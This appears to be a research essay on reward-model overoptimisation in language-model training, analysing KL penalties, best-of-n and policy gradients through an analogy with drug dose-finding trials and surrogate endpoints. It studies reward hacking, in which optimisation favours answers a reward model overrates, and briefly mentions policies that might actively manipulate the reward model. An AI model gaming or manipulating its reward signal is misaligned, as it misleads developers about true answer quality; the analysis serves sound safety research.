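Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, may not limit the damage from heavy-tailed errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

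Suppose the average proxy reward under the starting policy is zero, and the policy produces an answer with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the starting policy 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time it picks an answer with a proxy reward above 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 points, although the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead picks an answer with a proxy reward above a million 0.1% of the time, the average rises by at least 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats.

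Kwa and colleagues show that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. If true reward is not heavy-tailed, its average under such a policy stays close to its starting value. The policy would be hard to detect by reading its answers, because nearly all of them would look normal.

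This proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, in which case true reward might still improve. Capping the proxy reward also prevents the problem.

A KL penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. If r is the sum of quality and error, the ideal policy's weighting factor, e^(r/β), splits into e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β). The error factor has the same average for good and bad answers, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The average true reward is therefore the same as if the developer had optimised the true reward directly with the same β.

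The errors still move the policy further from its starting point, without changing the quality of its answers. If half of all answers are good, β is 0.5 and the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy gives good answers 88% of the time, the same share as with a perfect reward model. But the KL divergence is 2.3 nats instead of 0.3, because the policy also gives more probability to answers whose errors happen to be positive.

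The cancellation requires e^(error/β) to have a finite average. With heavy-tailed errors, the average is infinite for every β. With Laplace errors of scale b, it is finite only when β is greater than b, and as β falls towards b, true reward approaches the same plateau as under best-of-n.

### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one, Starling-7B, to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, which suggests light tails, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for unusually high-scoring inputs to Starling. A policy that produced the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from its starting point and gain only about 0.02 points of proxy reward.

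If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, true reward should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the errors depend on quality, so overrated answers also tend to be bad. Two other possible explanations they give are that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a more powerful search would find extreme scores in the open models too.

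Gui and colleagues' programming results support the first explanation. For six reward models, including Starling-7B, the top-scoring programs were less accurate than random ones. Starling-7B's ranking accuracy on programming was 39%, and three of the other five were also below the 50% that guessing would give. Heavy tails aren't needed to explain why these four models did badly, because even in ordinary comparisons they scored incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not.

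The highest-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to define the requested function and contain documentation, but less likely to include examples or checks. This fits the idea that the reward models overrate bad answers that look polished, but it is only a correlation. Nobody tested whether changing a program's style while keeping its content the same changed its score.

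True quality can fall back even when the reward model's errors average zero. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true reward is normally distributed and only answers of middling quality are scored with error. Those errors are also normally distributed, fairly large and zero on average. As optimisation gets stronger, the highest scores increasingly go to middling answers with large positive errors, and the average true reward returns to its starting value.

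For the ideal policy under a KL penalty, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact formula:

gain in true reward = covariance of true reward and e^(r/β) / (average of e^(r/β)).

The averages and the covariance are over answers from the starting policy. As β shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, much as a larger n does in best-of-n. True reward exceeds its starting average only if answers with a high weight also tend to be good.

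An invented example shows how true reward can rise and then fall without heavy tails. Before optimisation, 49% of answers are good and score 2, 49% are ordinary bad answers that score 1, and 2% are bad answers that look polished and score 4. The share of good answers rises to 60% with β = 1, then falls to 30% with β = 0.5 and less than 1% with β = 0.25. A moderate penalty mainly moves probability from ordinary bad answers to good ones, but a weak penalty moves it to the polished bad ones.

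As the penalty weakens, the weight on overrated answers grows exponentially. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss from an imperfect reward model as growing the same way, but the loss of true reward may not. In the example, that loss cannot exceed 100 percentage points, and the formula gives a loss of zero if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

The formula describes an ideal that ordinary training may not reach. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' tests on summaries and safety, best-of-n came close to the highest learned reward possible at each KL divergence, but three common training methods, including DPO, fell well short. The theory therefore describes best-of-n better than it describes a typical training run.

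Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent and zero on average, because the loss then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. But if all the models overrate polished answers, averaging leaves that shared error in place.

Another remedy is to select less strictly. In soft best-of-n, a developer draws n answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found that this reduces overoptimisation, particularly when the reward model is poor. Their upper bounds on the loss depend on a measure of error that shifts from the average squared error, when selection is very soft, to the largest squared error on any answer, when it is very strict. A smaller upper bound for soft selection doesn't guarantee a better result in each case, because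 the bound only limits how bad the result can be.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors are harmless under one method of optimisation and harmful under another. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. In their simplest model, each answer receives a push equal to

its current probability × (its proxy reward − the policy's average proxy reward).

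A positive push raises the answer's probability relative to others. Two kinds of scoring error therefore do little harm. If a bad answer's score is wrong but still below average, the answer loses probability anyway. If an answer is very improbable to begin with, the push is tiny whatever its score.

The second kind can be harmful under best-of-n. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but gets the highest score. With n = 1,000, 63% of sets contain at least one such answer, and best-of-n then returns it. A policy gradient run might hardly be affected over the same period, although Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers only a limited training time.

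An error in the reward model can even help the policy find the best answer. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. With a perfect reward model, training pushes the policy toward the mediocre answer about 18 times as strongly as toward the best one. The policy at first concentrates on the mediocre answer and may take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the best answer gains probability.

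Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is improbable enough at the start. In their simulations with these true rewards, the policy stalled at the mediocre answer. True reward can therefore level off during training even with a perfect reward model, so a developer who sees a plateau can't conclude that inaccurate scores caused it.

They found a similar effect in a real language model, which they trained to follow two instructions at once. In some tasks, the model initially satisfied one instruction much more often than the other. Giving half marks for each instruction could then lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success led it to learn both. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both ways of scoring usually worked. However, half marks sometimes worked better even when one instruction was easier at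 the start.

It is still hard to tell in advance which errors matter. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold model. Their accuracy measure, which ignores some of the harmless errors, usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary ranking accuracy. But the correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

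### Selection on error, not biology

Khalaf and colleagues trace overoptimisation to the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the answer with the highest proxy reward is likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

The winner's curse explains why the proxy reward exceeds the true reward, but it does not by itself make true reward fall. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the answer with the highest proxy reward is chosen from 10, its proxy reward averages 2.2, half from quality and half from error. If it is chosen from 100, the average is 3.5, split the same way, so quality rises along with the overestimate. For quality to fall, the errors must have heavy tails or depend on quality in a harmful way.

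Selecting on an imperfect measurement therefore explains why true quality keeps rising, levels off or falls under best-of-n. The three clinical curves have the same shapes but biological causes, such as receptors filling up or a two-ended drug no longer joining its targets. With a perfect reward model, neither the calibration curve nor the average true reward under best-of-n could fall, whereas a perfect measurement of tumour response would not change the drug's curve.

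Investigators who pick the dose with the highest observed response rate tend to overestimate how well it works, an error known as the winner's curse. This distorts their estimate of the dose-response curve but leaves the true curve unchanged. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model's errors affect which answers users receive, so they also change how true quality varies with n.

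## What corresponds to dose, toxicity and efficacy in a reward model

A dose-finding design uses data on doses, toxicities and responses, regardless of the underlying biology. To apply one to a reward model, a developer must first decide which quantities to treat as dose, toxicity and response. The matches in the table are inferences from how each quantity behaves.

| In a dose-finding trial | In reward-model optimisation |
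|---|---|
| Assigned dose | Number of samples, penalty strength or number of training steps |
| Exposure (how much drug reaches the blood) | KL divergence |
| Surrogate endpoint, such as tumour response | Proxy reward |
| The outcome that matters, such as survival | True reward |
| Toxicity | A separately measured harm, if there is one |

### Dose and exposure

The number of samples, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of training steps correspond to dose, because developers can set them in advance and assign them at random, as investigators do with a drug dose. A single sample, or no training at all, corresponds to no drug. A weaker KL penalty corresponds to a higher dose.

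In reinforcement learning, KL divergence depends on the chosen settings and on how the training run happens to go, much as a patient's blood level depends on the dose and on how the body handles the drug. Neither KL divergence nor blood level need rise in proportion to the dose. FDA's *Phosphatidylinositol 3-Kinase (PI3K) Inhibitors in Hematologic Malignancies* (2022) reports that absorption of idelalisib, a leukaemia drug, levelled off at 150 mg twice a day, so larger doses raised blood levels less than proportionally. KL divergence also rises less than proportionally with the dose in best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning without a penalty it grows faster than the number of steps.

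Exposure is useful to pharmacologists because different doses and schedules should have similar effects if they produce the same blood levels. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that, within reinforcement learning, the gold score at a given KL divergence was about the same whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

This regularity doesn't hold in comparisons with best-of-n, which achieves a similar improvement with far less KL divergence. Similarly, two drugs may have the same effect at very different blood concentrations.

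Behaviour can also change a lot while the KL divergence stays small. If training makes one harmful answer fifty times as common, from 0.1% to 5% of answers, the divergence can be as low as 0.15 nats.

Comparing patients by exposure can also mislead because patients with high blood levels may differ from the rest in other ways. Suppose a drug has no effect on survival and every patient takes the same dose. Half the patients are frail, and 30% of them survive the year, compared with 70% of the others. Frail patients clear the drug slowly, so 80% of them have high blood levels, compared with 20% of the others. As a result, 38% of patients with high levels survive, compared with 62% of those with low levels, which makes the drug appear to reduce survival.

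The same thing could happen with training runs. If some reward models have a flaw that is easy to exploit, runs that use them may move further in the same number of steps and end with worse answers. A high KL divergence would then be associated with worse answers even if the extra movement didn't cause them. Developers can avoid this by keeping the reward model fixed, varying the settings they control and comparing results by setting.

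In best-of-n, the prompt takes the place of the patient and, unlike a patient, can receive every dose. A developer who draws 64 answers can also see what would have happened with only the first four. In reinforcement learning, all prompts share one trained policy. Testing that policy on 1,000 prompts gives a precise estimate of its quality, but doesn't show how much a second run with the same settings would differ. For questions about training settings, the counterpart of a patient is therefore a whole training run, and few developers can afford many.

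### Why overoptimisation is not toxicity

Overoptimisation does not correspond to toxicity, although both are reasons not to increase the dose. Investigators record toxicity separately from efficacy, and toxicity can make a dose inadmissible even if that dose is the most effective.

Overoptimisation is a fall in the main outcome, so its clinical counterpart is a drug that becomes less effective at high doses. If true reward peaks at n = 100, a developer has no reason to draw more samples, even if they are free and cause no other harm. Treating overoptimisation as toxicity in a trial design would count the same loss twice, once as lower efficacy and once as harm.

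A harm is a fair counterpart to toxicity if the developer measures it separately, leaves it out of the true reward and sets a limit for it in advance. One candidate is the share of answers that contain dangerous instructions. Suppose this share is 0.5% with one sample, 1% with 4, 1.8% with 16 and 3% with 64, while the answers keep getting more useful. If the limit is 2%, 16 samples is the highest tolerable of these settings. The CriticHack experiments come close to this case, with a growing number of failures among the otherwise more successful robots.

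Such a harm does not necessarily increase with optimisation, though. If the reward model gives dangerous answers low scores, drawing more samples will make them rarer. A developer would have to check whether the harm rises or falls before using a trial design that assumes toxicity never falls as the dose rises.

Some harms could count as either toxicity or reduced efficacy. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised policies sometimes wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. If the true reward already reflects that preference, efficacy already accounts for the excess length, but the extra computation could still count as a separate harm. Similarly, in cancer trials, a death from side effects counts as toxicity and also shortens average survival.

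### The proxy reward as a surrogate endpoint

Tumour response stands in for longer survival or better health, much as the proxy reward stands in for answer quality. Both can be measured early and easily, and both usually correlate with the outcome that matters.

When a drug's response rate falls at high doses, investigators can see the surrogate itself fall. Under best-of-n, the average proxy reward can't fall as n increases, so it gives no such warning. A drug that keeps improving a surrogate while patients do worse is therefore a closer parallel to overoptimisation than a drug whose response rate peaks.

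*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a "surrogate paradox" in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paper illustrates this with Chen and colleagues' example of a drug for irregular heartbeats. The table applies the example's assumed probabilities to 1,000 patients.

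| | 300 patients who need a regular heartbeat to survive | 700 patients who nearly all survive anyway | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat without the drug | 98% | 2% | 31% |
| Regular heartbeat with the drug | 79% | 99% | 93% |
| Survivors without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

In the first group, 98% of patients with a regular heartbeat survive and none of the others do. In the second group, 99% of patients with a regular heartbeat survive, as do 98% of the others. Averaged over all patients, a regular heartbeat raises the chance of survival by 30 percentage points, and the drug raises the share of patients who have one by 62 points. The drug lowers survival by 5 points, although multiplying these two effects predicts a 19-point rise. This is because the drug mostly gives a regular heartbeat to patients who hardly need one to survive,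 while disrupting the heartbeat of some patients in the first group.

The drug in this example affects survival only through the heartbeat. For such cases, Yin and colleagues derive a threshold that the surrogate's effect on the outcome must exceed to rule out the paradox. Here the threshold is 37 percentage points, the sum of the 7% of treated patients who lack a regular heartbeat and the 30% of untreated patients who both have one and survive. The heartbeat's actual effect on survival is 30 points, which is too small to rule out the paradox.

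*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that was approved because it reduced ventricular arrhythmias, dangerous irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. In later trials, the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the statistician VanderWeele proposed for judging a surrogate. Might the treatment harm patients in a way that bypasses the surrogate? Might the surrogate and the outcome be correlated only because something else affects both? And might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

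For a reward model, the answer to the second question is clearly yes. Scores and quality are correlated because both depend on what the answer contains, not because a high score makes an answer good. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

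Reinforcement learning can also have the problem raised in the third question, because training could raise scores on many prompts where quality hardly changes and lower them on a few where quality matters a great deal. Best-of-n avoids this version of the problem because a larger n can't lower the average score on any prompt. On the first question, optimisation may worsen something the reward model does not assess, such as whether a cited source exists.

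### A haemoglobin target that harmed patients

People with chronic kidney disease often have too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Observational studies and small trials had linked higher haemoglobin levels to fewer heart complications and deaths. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports a trial called CHOIR, which tested whether aiming for a higher level would help. The trial randomised 1,432 patients to a target haemoglobin level of either 13.5 or 11.3 grams per decilitre. Doctors treated both groups with epoetin alfa, which stimulates the body to make red blood cells, and adjusted the dose to reach the target.

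The main outcome combined death, heart attack, stroke and hospital admission for heart failure. Over a median of 16 months, 125 of the 715 patients with the higher target (17.5%) had at least one of these events, compared with 97 of the 717 with the lower target (13.5%). The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these events over time, was 1.34 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

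The estimate of harm is uncertain. The trial stopped early, after its safety board judged that the higher target had less than a 5% chance of showing a benefit. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* reports that some researchers doubted the result because, by chance, the higher-target group included more patients with a history of high blood pressure or heart bypass surgery.

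*Erythropoiesis-stimulating agent dosing, haemoglobin and ferritin levels in UK haemodialysis patients 2005–13* summarises two other large trials that also did not find the expected benefit. In one, with 603 patients, a higher haemoglobin target did not reduce cardiovascular events. In the other, 4,038 patients with diabetes received either a similar drug or a placebo, and patients in the placebo group were given the drug only if their haemoglobin fell very low. Deaths and cardiovascular events were about equally common in the two groups, but strokes were nearly twice as common with the drug. British guidelines then lowered the haemoglobin target to between 10 and 12 grams per decilitre.

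Researchers still don't know why the higher target did harm. *Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* mentions larger doses, effects of the drug unrelated to red blood cells, and underlying inflammation as possible reasons. In CHOIR, patients with the higher target needed an average of 11,215 units of epoetin alfa a week, compared with 6,276 for those with the lower target.

The results look quite different when patients are sorted by the haemoglobin level they reached. Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008), in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes*, found that patients who reached their target did better than those who did not. Among those who reached it, the higher target carried no detectable extra risk.

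That doesn't establish that high haemoglobin is safe and only high doses are dangerous, even though patients on high doses did have more events. Patients whose haemoglobin rises easily may be healthier to begin with, and doctors gave the highest doses to patients who responded poorly. Random assignment balanced the two target groups, apart from chance differences, but not the patients who did and didn't reach their target. Developers who compare training runs by the KL divergence they reached face the same difficulty.

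### A cancer drug that improved response but not survival

PI3K inhibitors block enzymes that help cancerous white blood cells grow and survive. The FDA approved one of them, duvelisib, in 2018 based on the DUO trial, which randomly assigned 319 adults with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia or a closely related lymphoma, half to duvelisib and half to the antibody ofatumumab. In a briefing for its outside advisers, the FDA (2022) compared the early results with the patients' outcomes after about five years.

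| | Duvelisib | Ofatumumab |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who responded | 73.8% | 45.3% |
| Median time to progression or death | 13.1 months | 9.9 months |
| Deaths after a median follow-up of 63 months | 50% | 44% |
| Median survival | 52.3 months | 63.3 months |
| Deaths from adverse events | 15% | 3% |

Duvelisib roughly halved the rate of progression or death in the main analysis (hazard ratio 0.52), but patients did not live longer (hazard ratio for death 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.51). The trial therefore does not establish that the drug shortened lives, and a moderate survival benefit is also possible.

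Survival was hard to compare because 57% of the patients on ofatumumab switched to duvelisib after their cancer progressed, so the trial partly compared taking duvelisib early with taking it late. Fourteen patients in the duvelisib group died of infections, compared with one in the ofatumumab group. These deaths are a plausible reason why better control of the cancer did not lengthen survival. In June 2022 the FDA warned the public about a possible increased risk of death with duvelisib.

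Other trials make chance a less likely explanation. The FDA counted six randomised trials of PI3K inhibitors with worrying survival results, even though the drugs controlled the cancer better or appeared to, and called the pattern unprecedented in oncology. Some of these trials had recorded few deaths, so their individual estimates are imprecise.

The dose of duvelisib used in DUO, 25 mg twice a day, was probably part of the problem. In an earlier trial, response rates were similar at 25 mg and 75 mg, and some patients responded to as little as 8 mg. A 15 mg dose could produce blood levels that suppressed the drug's target as much as possible, while severe infections became more common as blood levels rose. The FDA concluded that 25 mg appeared to be too high.

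If response has levelled off and fatal side effects keep increasing, survival must eventually fall as the dose rises. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes the general point that when the risk of lethal toxicity grows along with the benefit through the surrogate, improving the surrogate may not improve survival. The resulting curves resemble overoptimisation, in that one measure holds up while the outcome that matters gets worse. But the investigators could count the infections separately, and a lower dose or better protection against infection might preserve the benefit. An overrated answer may just be a worse answer, with no identifiable side effect.

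### Using a biomarker without trusting it

Early measurements can still help if the final choice does not depend on them. In *DEMO*, Yang, Thall and Lin (2024) propose a trial design that uses a biomarker, such as the level of drug in the blood or the activity of the protein it targets, but explicitly does not treat it as a surrogate. In their model, the dose can affect toxicity, response and survival both through the biomarker and in other ways.

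A trial with this design has three stages:

1. Small groups of patients receive increasing doses. Investigators drop doses that are too toxic, and also low doses that appear to be biologically inactive. To find those, statisticians calculate how probable it is that the average biomarker level jumps at each dose. If the probability of a jump at dose 3 is above 50%, for instance, investigators drop doses 1 and 2.
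2. Investigators randomise more patients among the remaining doses and drop those with too low a response rate.
3. They randomise further patients among the best few doses, follow them for longer and choose the dose with the highest average survival time up to a fixed date.

From the second stage, statisticians model the biomarker with an Emax curve, which can only rise with dose. For response they use

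ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d + β₂d² + β₃B,

where p is the response rate, d the dose and B the biomarker level. The squared term allows response to fall at high doses even while the biomarker rises.

One of the simulated scenarios shows why survival needs its own measurement. Yang and colleagues set the true values as follows.

| Dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average biomarker level | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
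| Response rate | 7% | 14% | 32% | 41% | 42% | 44% |
| Toxicity rate | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 27% | 55% |
| Average survival within one year (months) | 2.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Response keeps rising to the highest dose, but survival peaks at dose 3. DEMO chose dose 3 in 94% of simulated trials. U-BOIN, which uses only response and toxicity, chose it in 15% and usually picked dose 4 or 5. DEMO used more patients, 82 on average compared with 60, but extra patients would not have helped U-BOIN much, because the best dose judged by response and toxicity alone differs from the best dose for survival.

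A third design, which measured survival but no biomarker, chose dose 3 in 72% of trials. In four other scenarios it came within four percentage points of DEMO. Most of DEMO's advantage over U-BOIN therefore seems to come from following patients for longer, and the biomarker mainly helps to decide which doses get the longer follow-up.

A developer could use the proxy reward in a similar way. Settings that have hardly raised it are unlikely to have improved the answers much, so the developer could drop them and pay people to judge answers from the others. The developer would then use those judgements to choose a setting.

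### A drug does not search

The analogy between proxy reward and surrogate endpoint is weakest on search. Raising a dose adds more of the same molecule, without any search for different ways to shrink a tumour on a scan. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both search among many answers for high scores, so they tend to find ones that the reward model overrates, even when the policy has no intention to deceive.

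Gao and colleagues suspect that true reward fell in their experiments mainly because optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They also consider policies that actively manipulate the reward model. They think their own models were too weak to do this, but warn that their fitted curves might not hold for more capable ones.

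Drug companies search when they choose which molecule to develop. Suppose a company tests 10,000 compounds for their effect on a biomarker and develops the one with the best result. That compound may have come first because it changes the biomarker in an unusual way that does nothing for patients, much as the best-scoring of 10,000 answers may have come first because of a flaw in the reward model. But raising the dose of the chosen compound does not repeat the search.

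In best-of-n, every increase in the dose extends the search to rarer answers. A developer who has compared proxy and true reward at n = 16 must compare them again at n = 1,000, because many of the answers that win at the higher n will have been too rare to appear in the first comparison.

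## Rising curves and single peaks as assumptions

Trials test only a few doses, and a developer who pays people to judge answers can measure true reward at only a few settings. To choose a dose or setting from so few measurements, both have to assume something about the rest of the curve. Dose-finding designs usually assume that toxicity never falls as the dose rises and that efficacy has at most one peak. For reward models, one can prove that the proxy reward never falls, but a published theorem that true reward has at most one peak under best-of-n is false.

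### Toxicity and dose

Larger doses usually cause more side effects because more of the drug reaches healthy tissue. Zang and colleagues write that this generalisation may not hold for molecularly targeted agents. The targeted drug vemurafenib strengthens a growth signal in cells without the BRAF mutation, but only at low concentrations, so a side effect caused by the stronger signal could, in principle, become rarer as the dose rises.

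The designs by Zang and colleagues nevertheless use isotonic smoothing so that estimated toxicity never falls as the dose rises. This lets the results at one dose inform the estimates for neighbouring doses, which is valuable when only three or six patients have received each dose.

If the assumption is wrong, more data may not correct the error. Suppose the limit is 30% and the true toxicity rate is 50% at dose 2 but 20% at dose 3. With many patients split equally between the two doses, the probability that a dose is too toxic approaches 100% for dose 2 and 0% for dose 3. Smoothing replaces both with 50%, which is below the 80% threshold, so dose 2 stays admissible however strong the evidence against it.

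### Why the proxy reward cannot fall

The corresponding claim about proxy reward is a theorem, at least for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Let λ = 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. The ideal policy gives answer y the probability

π_λ(y) = π(y) × e^(λr(y)) / Z(λ),

where π(y) is the answer's starting probability, r(y) is its proxy reward, and Z(λ) is the sum of π(y) × e^(λr(y)) over all answers.

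*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy does as well. For any policy μ, the average proxy reward minus the KL penalty equals

(ln Z(λ) − KL divergence of μ from π_λ) / λ.

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero if μ is the ideal policy and positive otherwise, so any other policy gets a lower total.

Now take any property g of an answer, such as its length, its proxy reward or its true reward. Its average under the ideal policy is

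A(λ) = [sum of π(y) × g(y) × e^(λr(y))] / Z(λ).

Differentiating e^(λr) with respect to λ multiplies it by r. The quotient rule then gives

dA/dλ = average of (g × r) − (average of g) × (average of r),

with all averages taken under the current policy. The right-hand side is the covariance of g and r, which is positive if answers with a higher proxy reward tend to have more of the property g.

If g is the proxy reward, the covariance becomes the variance of the proxy reward, which can't be negative. The average proxy reward therefore rises with λ unless all answers have the same score, in which case it stays level. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) derives a similar result for the KL divergence, which grows at a rate of λ times the same variance.

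These results describe the ideal policy, so they don't guarantee that the proxy reward rises at every step of a real training run.

### When true reward falls

If g is the true reward, its slope is the covariance of true and proxy reward, so true reward rises while the covariance is positive and falls while it is negative.

The earlier example with polished bad answers shows the change of sign. Good answers score 2 there, ordinary bad ones 1 and polished bad ones 4. If a good answer has a true reward of 1 and a bad one has 0, the covariance is

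share of good answers × (2 − average proxy reward).

The share of good answers therefore peaks when the average proxy reward reaches 2, the score of a good answer. This happens at λ = ln(12.25)/3, or about 0.84.

| λ | Average proxy reward | Variance of proxy reward | Good answers | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 0.37 | 49% | +0.22 |
| 0.84 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 61% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.14 | 0.92 | 60% | −0.08 |
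| 2 | 3.28 | 1.04 | 30% | −0.38 |

A developer could plot true reward against λ, KL divergence or average proxy reward. All three increase together, so the choice of axis can't add or remove a peak. On a plot of average true reward against average proxy reward, the slope at each point is the covariance of the two rewards divided by the variance of the proxy reward. A straight line fitted to the true and proxy rewards of the current policy's individual answers has the same slope.

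The covariance must be computed under the current policy. Even if a reward model agrees well with true reward on the starting policy's answers, optimising against it can lower true reward later, once polished bad answers have become common. At λ = 1 in the example, the policy is still 11 percentage points better than at the start, but increasing λ further would make it worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a formula for the total change in any behaviour, with the same form as Monteiro Paes and colleagues' formula for true reward. It uses a covariance under the starting policy, so its sign shows whether the policy has improved overall, not whether more optimisation pressure would help.

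The covariance also has to be calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged, because optimisation changes only which answer a prompt gets. Suppose a reward model gives scores around 5 to answers to easy prompts, most of which are right, and around 1 to answers to hard prompts, most of which are wrong. Scores and correctness are then strongly correlated over all answers, but if wrong answers score slightly higher than right ones within each prompt, optimisation lowers true reward.

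A stronger KL penalty does not solve this problem. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same covariance to study how fast a policy moves towards a set of hard cases. Reducing λ slows the movement but cannot guarantee that the policy moves away from those cases unless the developer knows something about where they are.

### One peak in dose-finding

No similar calculation gives the slope of a drug's efficacy curve, so trial statisticians have to rely on judgement about its shape. Zang and colleagues assume at most one peak. Under this assumption, efficacy can keep rising, level off, peak and then fall, or fall from the start, but it cannot fall and then rise again.

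With three doses, the single-peak assumption excludes only patterns in which the middle dose is the least effective. It becomes much more restrictive with more doses. With five doses that all have different response rates, only 16 of the 120 possible orders have a single peak.

Zang and colleagues accept that curves with several peaks are possible but write, without citing data, that they "rarely occur within the therapeutic dose range". The large collections of trials in other diseases offer some indirect support, since most of their curves had no peak, but these collections exclude cancer drugs.

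### A theorem about best-of-n

For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that there is at most one turning point as n grows. Their Theorem 1 covers any true reward that is bounded and not negative. They conclude that only four patterns are possible: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall ("reward hacking"), a fall and then a rise ("reward grokking"), or a steady fall.

Their NeurIPS 2025 slides repeat the claim that true reward has at most one extremum. HedgeTune, their method for choosing n, relies on this claim.

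A simple calibration curve disproves the theorem. Let Q(u), the average true reward at quantile u of the proxy ranking, be 0 below u = 0.5, 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, 0 from 0.9 to 0.999, and 1 above 0.999. This could happen if the reward model ranks clumsy wrong answers lowest, then most correct answers, then polished wrong answers, and then a few outstanding correct answers at the top.

Best-of-n returns an answer below quantile u with probability uⁿ, so the average true reward is

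V(n) = (0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| Samples (n) | Average true reward, V(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.36 |
| 45 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.39 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 |

True reward rises until n = 3, falls until n = 45 and then rises again, even though Q is bounded and never negative. The jumps in Q don't cause this pattern, because replacing them with steep slopes would hardly change the table.

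The mistake is in how the proof counts changes of sign. Under best-of-n, the slope of V(n) is the average of

Q(u) × (1/n + ln u).

The expression in brackets is negative for low u and positive for high u. Since Q is never negative, the product changes sign at most once as u increases. Khalaf and colleagues use a theorem by Samuel Karlin to conclude that the slope of V(n) also changes sign at most once as n increases.

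Karlin's theorem requires a fixed function of u, but this product changes with n. The expression in brackets changes sign at u = 0.72 when n = 3 and at u = 0.98 when n = 45.

The argument would also rule out the pattern that Khalaf and colleagues set out to explain, in which true reward rises and then falls. Karlin's theorem preserves the order of the signs, so the slope of V(n) could change only from negative to positive.

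Their rule for telling the four patterns apart has a similar problem, because it uses only the slope of Q at the two ends of the ranking. If Q slopes upwards at the bottom and downwards at the top, the rule predicts a rise followed by a fall. Suppose Q rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then falls steadily back to 0. The rule predicts that V(n) will rise at first. But a random answer averages a true reward of 0.50 and the higher-ranked of two averages 0.37, so selection lowers the true reward from the start.

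### What guarantees a single peak

Gui and colleagues prove the weaker result that V(n) can't have more turning points than Q. They call this shape transfer. If Q never falls, neither does V(n), and if Q has a single peak, V(n) has at most one.

Their proof starts with the effect of one more sample. An extra answer matters only if it scores higher than the best of the first n. For any quantile u, the probability that the first n answers all fall below u and the new one lands above it is uⁿ × (1 − u). The extra sample therefore changes the average true reward by

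V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ × (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u. In the counterexample, Q changes only at three points, so the integral reduces to

0.5 × 0.5ⁿ − 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ.

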